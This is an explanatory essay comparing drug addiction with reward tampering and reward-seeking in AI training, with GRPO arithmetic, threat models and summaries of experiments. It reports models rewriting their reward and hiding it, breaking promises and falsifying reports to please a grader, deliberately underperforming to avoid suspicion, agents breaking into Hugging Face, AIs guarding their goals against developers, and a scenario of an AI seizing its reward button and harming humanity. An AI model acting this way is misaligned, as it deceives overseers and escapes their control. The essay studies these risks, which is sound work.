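| Tolerance | The pleasure fades | The training signal can vanish |
| Withdrawal | Sickness and distress | Probably none, unless its design produces some |
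| Price | Money and lost earnings | The effort of getting past security |
| Law | Arrest and prison | No direct penalty |
| Stigma | Other people's contempt | At most, a trained aversion to cheating |
| Loss of other goals | Neglected family and work | Neglected tasks, and possibly changed goals |
| Detection | Loss of a job or licence | Retraining or shutdown |

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner note in *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents* that addicts' mental abilities tend to decline, which limits the harm they can do to others. By default, an AI that tampered with its reward would not decline in this way. The paper mentions the idea of giving an AI less computing power as its reward accumulates, which would be a kind of artificial intoxication.

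Reward improves an AI's abilities only while it depends on doing the task well. One commenter on LessWrong argued that reward would even make an AI more capable, because training improves whatever earns reward, but an AI that gets full marks by editing its score learns nothing from practice. It would probably stop improving but not get worse.

Withdrawal happens because the body adapts to a drug, and a program may not adapt in the same way. Byrnes has wondered whether developers could build an AI that is drawn to reward but feels little distress without it, but did not know the answer. An AI may also lack the boredom and diminishing returns that limit pleasure-seeking in animals. Tomasik points out that a simple reward learner without these limits may exploit a single source of reward until it dies of exhaustion. Evolution gave animals such limits because a tenth meal is worth less to them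 than the first.

Developers can easily supply reward, since it is only a number. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that developers could guarantee a model the maximum score while people are using it, as long as it didn't behave dangerously. Similarly, some clinics give heroin to dependent patients, who then crave it less and commit fewer crimes. The model would have to believe the promise, however. Redwood Research warns that satisfying a model in this way might make it less useful, and few of the heroin patients found jobs after treatment.

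No court can imprison an AI, but developers can train it to avoid cheating. Sometimes they instead tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring, so that it is still following instructions if it does. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Similarly, a surgical patient who takes opioids on a doctor's advice isn't breaking any rules.

Detection may matter less to an AI than to a doctor. An anaesthetist caught injecting fentanyl can lose their career, but an AI that wants only a high score on its current task has no such reason to fear being caught, because retraining happens afterwards and cannot lower that score. Redwood Research therefore expects such systems to misbehave in ways that developers notice, at least at first. An AI that wanted developers to keep using it would have more to fear from detection, and so more reason to hide its misbehaviour. If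 developers train away only the misbehaviour they see, they may end up with an AI that is better at concealing it.

### Does a faked reward wear off?

The closest thing to tolerance in AI training comes from arithmetic, not from a body's attempt to restore its balance. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the results. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a large Chinese language model, gives the formula:

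advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward in the group) ÷ spread of rewards in the group

The spread is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with the others for the same prompt.

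An invented example shows what this could mean for tampering. A model makes eight attempts at a task that is too hard for it. Honest attempts fail and score 0, while any attempt in which the model edits its own score gets 1.

| Attempts that tamper | Advantage of each tampering attempt | Advantage of each honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
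| 8 of 8 | 0 | No honest attempts |

In the first row, the average is 0.125 and the spread is about 0.33, so the advantage is 0.875 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a quicker formula for when only two scores are possible: a successful attempt's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, which here is √7.

When only one of the eight attempts tampers, training strongly reinforces it, so tampering spreads. Once all eight tamper, they all score 1 and none is better than average, so the scores no longer give training a signal and the model keeps tampering.

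*ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update is exactly zero when all the rewards are equal. Some developers add a separate pull towards an earlier version of the model, which could slowly weaken a habit of tampering if that version did not tamper. DeepSeek's formula includes this pull, but He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, left it out when they trained models on mathematics problems. They found that the reward-driven signal vanished completely in 28–45% of training batches, so this often happens without tampering, and that the usual accuracy graphs did not reveal it.

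Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a more general explanation, using an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in how common a habit is = covariance of the habit with how much training strengthens each attempt

Covariance measures how far two things vary together. If the AI tampers on every attempt, the habit doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and the habit neither grows nor shrinks. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that solved arithmetic problems with hints, some of them wrong, and earned reward only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong hints influenced the model, although the reward did not depend on following hints. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes reward as rising only as fast as the remaining spread allows, then levelling off.

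The vanishing signal resembles tolerance in some ways. A heroin user can respond to tolerance by taking a larger dose. If the score has no upper limit and one attempt writes 1,000 while the other seven write 1, the first has an advantage of 2.65, so training would favour larger and larger numbers. The third row of the table also looks a little like withdrawal. Tampering brings almost no advantage by then, but an attempt that fails to tamper gets a large penalty. (The formula doesn't imply that the model feels anything.)

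However, a faked reward with a fixed maximum behaves more like an ordinary reward that the learner has come to expect than like cocaine in Redish's original model, where every dose makes the drug seem more valuable.

A very large faked reward could also obscure the difference between the real ones. Suppose an AI makes eight attempts at a task. Four succeed honestly and score 1, three fail and score 0, and in the last the AI tampers with its reward and sets it to 1,000. The successes get an advantage of −0.377 and the failures −0.380, so training discourages good work almost as strongly as bad work. This is perhaps the closest an AI in training comes to losing interest in its job, as a person on drugs might.

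### An AI that is hooked on a button

Byrnes describes an AI that would be much easier to addict than a person. In *Reward button alignment*, developers connect the reward of an advanced, brain-like AI to a button on a wall and press it a few times while the AI watches. The AI would have to experience the reward before it wanted more, as a person would with cocaine. The developers can then offer it a press in return for work. For example, they might give it $100,000, ask it to make $1 billion, and spend a year checking for fraud before they press the button.

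Byrnes calls this a terrible plan. Once the AI could seize the button, it would no longer need to work for presses. It would also probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity, if it could, to stop people from interfering.

One commenter doubted that the AI would stay addicted, because people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that they want this because they have many inborn drives, so the drug competes with other things for their attention. To make the plan work, developers would first turn off the AI's other drives, leaving it like a depressed person who no longer cares about music, friends or learning, except that it would still care about the button.

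Such an AI could not be like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, or like the woman who begged her family to limit her access to her electrode. It would have no family, work or curiosity to protect, so even if the values reading is right about people, that reading gives this AI no reason to refuse.

Byrnes agrees with Turner that an AI trained by reward need not want its reward button pressed, but thinks developers could deliberately create one that did. He also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward itself, just as wanting dinner is different from wanting the reward signal that dinner produces. An AI that seized the button for either reason would still be tampering with its reward.

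### Would a low rate of tampering be reassuring?

If 3 in 1,000 people with easy access to a drug misuse it, a hospital can usually cope. The same rate among powerful AI systems could be far more dangerous, partly because a developer may run one model as a million copies.

The danger depends on whether the copies fail separately or together. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering, the chance that at least one of a million copies does so is:

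1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

But copies of the same model have the same parameters, so they may share a weakness. Trainee anaesthetists differ from one another, and about 3 in 1,000 misuse opioids. If 3 in 1,000 models were prone to tampering, a developer who ran a million copies of one model would have a 99.7% chance that none of them were prone to it and a 0.3% chance that all of them were. The average number of copies prone to tampering is the same as if the copies differed like people, but the worst outcome is much worse.

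A rare failure would be grave only if the AI had enough power to do great harm, and most tampering might just spoil a test result. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why a more advanced agent could be dangerous. If people send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. Nothing it observes can prove this wrong, so it has a reason to take control of the reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the paper's conclusion that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food, which is far more harm than any heroin user could do.

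Running many copies also has safety advantages. If a model tampers once in 10,000 attempts, a million tests should reveal about 100 cases, and developers can then retrain every copy at once, which nobody can do with people. Tests are less useful if the model can detect them. Redwood Research adds that copies which each seek reward for their own task have no common goal, and that one would report another if this earned it a reward.

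However, a single copy that developed a more ambitious goal might spread it through shared memory files or code, or promise other copies reward for helping. Redwood Research cites the chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, as an example of a trait spreading between copies.

We therefore can't judge from the human figures whether a given rate of tampering would be safe. A rate that would be low for drug use could be far too high for an AI able to defend its reward by force.

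### Would an AI refuse in order to protect its goals?

Tampering with its reward could change an AI's goals, and that risk doesn't depend on the AI having a body, paying for the reward or facing the police. Turner's robot leaves its button alone to avoid such a change. Byrnes, in the commentary on his button proposal, expects that advanced AIs will almost certainly prefer to keep their current values, even if changing them would bring more reward.

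Tomasik thought AIs should protect their goals more carefully than people do, because computers can store goals digitally and correct copying errors. That would be harder for a language model, which has no separate file listing its goals. Whatever goals it has depend on the same parameters that training keeps adjusting.

This reason to refuse also no longer applies after training. If nobody uses the faked score to update the model, tampering brings no reward in the usual sense, but it doesn't change the model's goals either. An AI that already wanted a high score might then fake one without losing anything else it cared about. Finding out how often training produces an AI that wants reward requires experiments, such as those in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

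An AI that refused to tamper with its reward because it wanted to protect its goals might still be unsafe. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the argument, says an AI would probably want control of its reward button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it disliked. It would then have a reason to keep its developers from pressing the button, even if it never pressed it itself.

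## What do trained AI systems do when their reward is within reach?

In experiments, AI systems have rarely rewritten their own reward, even when they could easily have done so. But they often cheat on tasks. Reinforcement learning also made at least one model more willing to do what it thought would score well, even when it believed its developers wanted something else. No experiment so far has shown that ordinary training produces a system that would reliably abandon its task just to get reward.

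### Cheating, tampering and wanting reward

Specification gaming means earning reward through a solution the designers didn't intend. For example, a model asked to write a program might hard-code the answers to the tests it expects. Reward tampering means interfering with the reward mechanism itself. Reward-seeking is a motive, and a model with that motive might do either of these, or do the task properly, depending on which it expected to score best.

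People often call both cheating and tampering "reward hacking". Turner's later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that the shared name has misled readers into treating every model that cheats as evidence that AI systems want reward. Turner thinks nearly all the bad behaviour seen in models by then was specification gaming.

The line between the two can be hard to draw. One reader of the essay described an AI that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another reader compared the timer to a camera that supplies information to the reward system without being part of it, and on that view the AI was only cheating.

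The motive is harder still to identify. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination of motive and behaviour:

| | Behaves as intended | Finds an unintended route to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about reward | Decides not to fake test results because a grader would probably notice | Fakes test results because it expects a higher score |
| Does not reason about reward | Simply solves the coding task | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points |

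The two models in the middle column write the same honest program, but for different reasons, just as one person may refuse heroin for fear of arrest and another for the sake of their children. Watching the models work will not show which reason each one has.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning only partly shows whether they want reward. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may also be copying how AI systems talk in its training text, or it may want reward only as a means to something else. A model can also want reward without writing about it.

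### An early test of tampering

The best-known experiment on reward tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a version of the chatbot Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the model a task where it could edit the code for its own reward, which they had never trained it to do.

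The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In seven of those 45, it also changed the tests in a way that would hide what it had done. Turner gives the figure as 8 in 33,000, which is close to the seven but well below the 45. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

Turner takes the low rate as support for the 2022 argument that reward-trained systems won't mainly pursue reward. The rate does count against the idea that a model will take reward whenever it can. But the comparison with the helpful model suggests that rewarding milder misbehaviour made tampering more likely, and the researchers had to set up that training deliberately. The model was also much less capable than current ones, so it may sometimes have left its reward alone because it didn't notice that it could tamper with it.

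A more recent paper, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, found that language models can learn to manipulate a score field that developers have left exposed. Models also learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, and to exaggerate how likely their answers were to be correct. In some cases a model's ordinary performance held steady or improved as it used one of these shortcuts more often, so developers who watched only performance would have missed the problem. Some shortcuts spread during further training or became harder to remove.

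### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model does good work only to get a high score from an automated grader, it should behave differently once it believes the grader rewards something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to look for reward-seeking. The researchers were at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

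Telling a model directly what its grader wants does not work well, because the model may not believe it or suspect a test. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred double ones. Another copy read the opposite. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no example to imitate.

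The conflict between the grader and the users is essential. In early trials, models that learned only about the grader's taste sometimes inferred that users shared it, so a model that wanted to help users would have changed its behaviour too. With two opposing beliefs, the researchers could calculate:

gap = share using single quotes when only the grader wants them − share using single quotes when only users want them

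The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always obeys the grader, −100 for one that always obeys users, and zero for one that ignores both.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. But the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

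### What happened to o3

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. When the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how much the versions favored one over the other changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become better at following whatever they read.

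The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks are harmless. A supervisor made the model promise never to use a particular file-editing tool, and the model could only finish its coding task by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, but only 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

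In the 9% condition, the late version seems to have kept its promise largely because it expected honesty to score well, much as Ana in the earlier example refuses heroin only because the consequences are too severe. Before the model read any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. The table shows how far each model's behaviour shifted in the grader's favour. The figures for o3 come from the promise test and the others come from a choice between two styles of code, so they can be meaningfully compared only within a pair.

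| Model | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|
| o3, early in training | 16 points |
| o3, late in training | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, after learning to edit tests | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, after learning to edit tests | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only that one trick would not explain why the models started writing the kind of code the grader preferred. They seem to have learned something more general about pleasing whoever scores them.

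### How strong is this evidence?

The results for o3 are the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but they come from one training run. Most of the tasks were short, and the versions tested had not received the safety training developers normally add. Training a model on invented documents may also change it in ways the researchers did not intend.

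In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The work was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues say they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents did not work. Reinforcement learning may also have changed Olmo less than it changed o3.

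Other evidence suggests that o3 is not unusual. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned one. They also describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

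In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored, according to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, argues that training had surely never rewarded such break-ins, so the agents must have worked out for themselves that one would help them score well. That is plausible, but an agent that badly wanted to complete its task and judged success by the score might have done the same.

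The o3 study also cannot show whether a model wants reward for its own sake. A model counts as reward-seeking in the study if its beliefs about the grader change what it does, whatever the reason. A model that satisfied its grader only to stop developers from changing its goals would also count.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Turner conceded in 2022 that training on many different tasks might encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test arguments like this quantitatively.

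An invented example shows why variety in tasks might matter. A model practises several kinds of task in turn. Each kind has its own trick for getting full marks, which the model uses at first in 1 attempt in 128. The model can also get full marks on any task by reward-seeking, which here means working out what the grader wants, but at first it does this only about once in a million attempts. Each round of practice doubles how often the model uses any strategy that works on that task. A trick then needs 7 rounds on its own kind of task to become the model's usual strategy there, while reward-seeking needs 20 rounds on tasks of any kind.

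| Kinds of task | Total rounds until the tricks take over | Total rounds until reward-seeking takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 20 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 |

When there are three or more kinds of task, reward-seeking takes over before the tricks do, even though it began about 8,000 times rarer than any of the tricks. With only one or two kinds of task, the tricks take over first.

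*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. Reward-seeking can prevail even if an AI is very unlikely to reason about reward at first, but the less likely that reasoning is, the more varied the training must be.

Both examples leave out an alternative to reward-seeking, which is trying to do what the developers want. This also works on nearly every task, as long as the grader rewards it. Variety in the tasks should therefore favour both honest effort and reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over honest effort only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, for example when the tests contain a mistake. Better grading might then matter more than reducing variety.

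### Models that set their own reward

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, score its own answers from 0 to 9 during training. A model that can choose its own score might learn only to give itself full marks. In half of the 60 training runs, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong only asked the model what score it would give its answer.

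The runs all began with the same model and the same questions but turned out very differently. Some models ended up claiming human-like feelings, others declared their love for the universe or their loyalty to a political party, and some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to call its own answer "a complete and well-structured draft" worth 10 out of 10. This behavior is the closest to wireheading, since the model praised its work instead of improving it.

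This is a weak test of whether a model wants reward. Training used the scores to strengthen some answers over others, but did not directly reward the model for choosing a high number. Because Zhong used GRPO, a model that gave every answer a 9 would have received no training signal. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and such a small model may not have understood what it could do with its scores.

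### Inputs that act like drugs

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, came closer to giving AI systems a drug in a study of 56 models, which Gioino (2026) reports on in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*. The researchers created inputs they called "euphorics" by repeatedly asking a model which of two things it preferred and adjusting the input to make it more attractive. Some inputs described pleasant things, such as sunlight through leaves or the smell of fresh bread. Others were images that started as random dots and could still look like static to a person after these adjustments.

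Models that received euphorics described themselves as happier and wrote more cheerful text. When they could choose repeatedly between several options, they came to mostly pick the one that delivered a euphoric. They were also more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them more euphorics.

We would expect the models to choose these inputs repeatedly, because the researchers had designed the inputs to be whatever the models preferred. The increased compliance is more interesting, because the models gave up something that training had taught them to protect, much like a person who breaks a promise to get heroin. But people can often talk language models into breaking rules by other means, so the increased compliance does not show that the promised experience had an unusually strong influence on them.

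Unlike heroin, which often interferes with work, the euphoric images did not make the models noticeably worse at standard tests of ability. A euphoric is also not reward in the technical sense, because it is an input and does not adjust the model's parameters. The experiment is therefore about what models like, or act as if they like, and provides little evidence about whether they would tamper with a score.

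Whether the models feel anything is a separate question. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, accepts that they may have learned to sound happy or distressed because people rated such answers highly. The philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks it is unclear whether a model that expresses pleasure feels it or is playing a character who would.

### Turner's revised view

Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that training will produce a system that pursues reward, mainly because of how language models learn. Before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on an enormous amount of text, including discussions of reward and of AI systems that seek it. Turner had argued that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training to become a system's main goal, and that a system would have no concept of reward that early. He has withdrawn that argument because a language model can think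 about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen those thoughts if they lead to high scores.

Byrnes explains why early values last, but his explanation works only if thoughts about the world come before thoughts about reward. A language model can have both when reinforcement learning starts, which removes one of the main similarities between people and language models.

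Turner gives two further reasons. A model may learn from its training text that clever AI systems always seek reward, and then seek reward itself once it identifies as one. Language models have also turned out to be easier to direct than Turner expected, so developers could probably make one pursue reward by telling it to.

Even so, Turner predicts that training will not turn a system into a true reward optimiser unless someone intends it to. The test is a choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward. To count, a system must:

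- choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in many different situations;
- have learned to do so through ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that taught it to maximise reward;
- try to influence the reward itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever sets it.

None of the experiments described here meets the test. In Anthropic's experiment, the model rewrote its reward in 0.14% of trials. The late version of o3 broke its promise far more than 70% of the time, but it did so to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. The models that edited their test files come closest to tampering, but they learned to do so because their training rewarded it, and nobody offered them that choice either.

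The test is demanding, and a system could be dangerous without passing it, just as someone who would never take heroin may still do a great deal of harm to win a prize. One reader who replied to Turner thought that o3 would not short-circuit its own reward if it could, but did want to "solve the task", even by interfering with the tests. The reader argued that if later models want this more strongly, they could be unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimiser.

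### Other things a trained system might want

Reward is only one of the things an AI might pursue if training selects for whatever scores well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term for AI systems that want reward or something closely tied to it, by analogy with evolutionary fitness. Such a goal is simple and applies to every task. It also needs less reasoning than scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only to help it pursue some other goal later. A scheming AI has to keep track of when good behaviour still serves its real goal, and training might gradually remove that extra reasoning if the AI never uses it.

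One kind of fitness-seeker wants a high total reward for its current attempt at a task. Another wants training to strengthen its current action as much as possible. In many training methods, that depends on the action's return:

return = reward now + discount × next reward + discount² × the reward after that + …

Suppose one action brings 10 points immediately and another brings 11 points two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the later reward is worth 11 × 0.9², or about 8.9. An AI that maximized its total points would wait for the 11, while one that maximized the discounted return on its current action would take the 10. Language models usually get a single score at the end, so the two kinds of AI would normally behave alike. Redwood Research thinks the second kind might be safer, since an AI could hardly seize power with a single action.

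A third kind of system aims to keep developers using it, and will give up reward to do so. It might leave its score alone because tampering could lead developers to replace it, much as a doctor may avoid fentanyl to keep a medical licence. This would look like loyalty to the task, although the system might have no such loyalty.

Redwood Research suggests using "honest tests" to try to expose reward-seekers. Developers would give an AI real control of its own training inside a sealed-off system, tell it truthfully what it could do, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. This is close to offering someone a free, legal drug. An AI that wanted only its current reward should take the offer, even if it knew that developers would then refuse to release it.

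It is hard to get the AI to believe the offer. Developers could build a reputation for honesty, but if they also trained the AI on the results, it might learn to distrust them instead. In a simpler test by Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 had to choose between a coding style that the grader preferred and one that users preferred. It recognised the choice as a test and used the users' style. Another model wrote that it should follow users' preference because graders would reward it for doing so.
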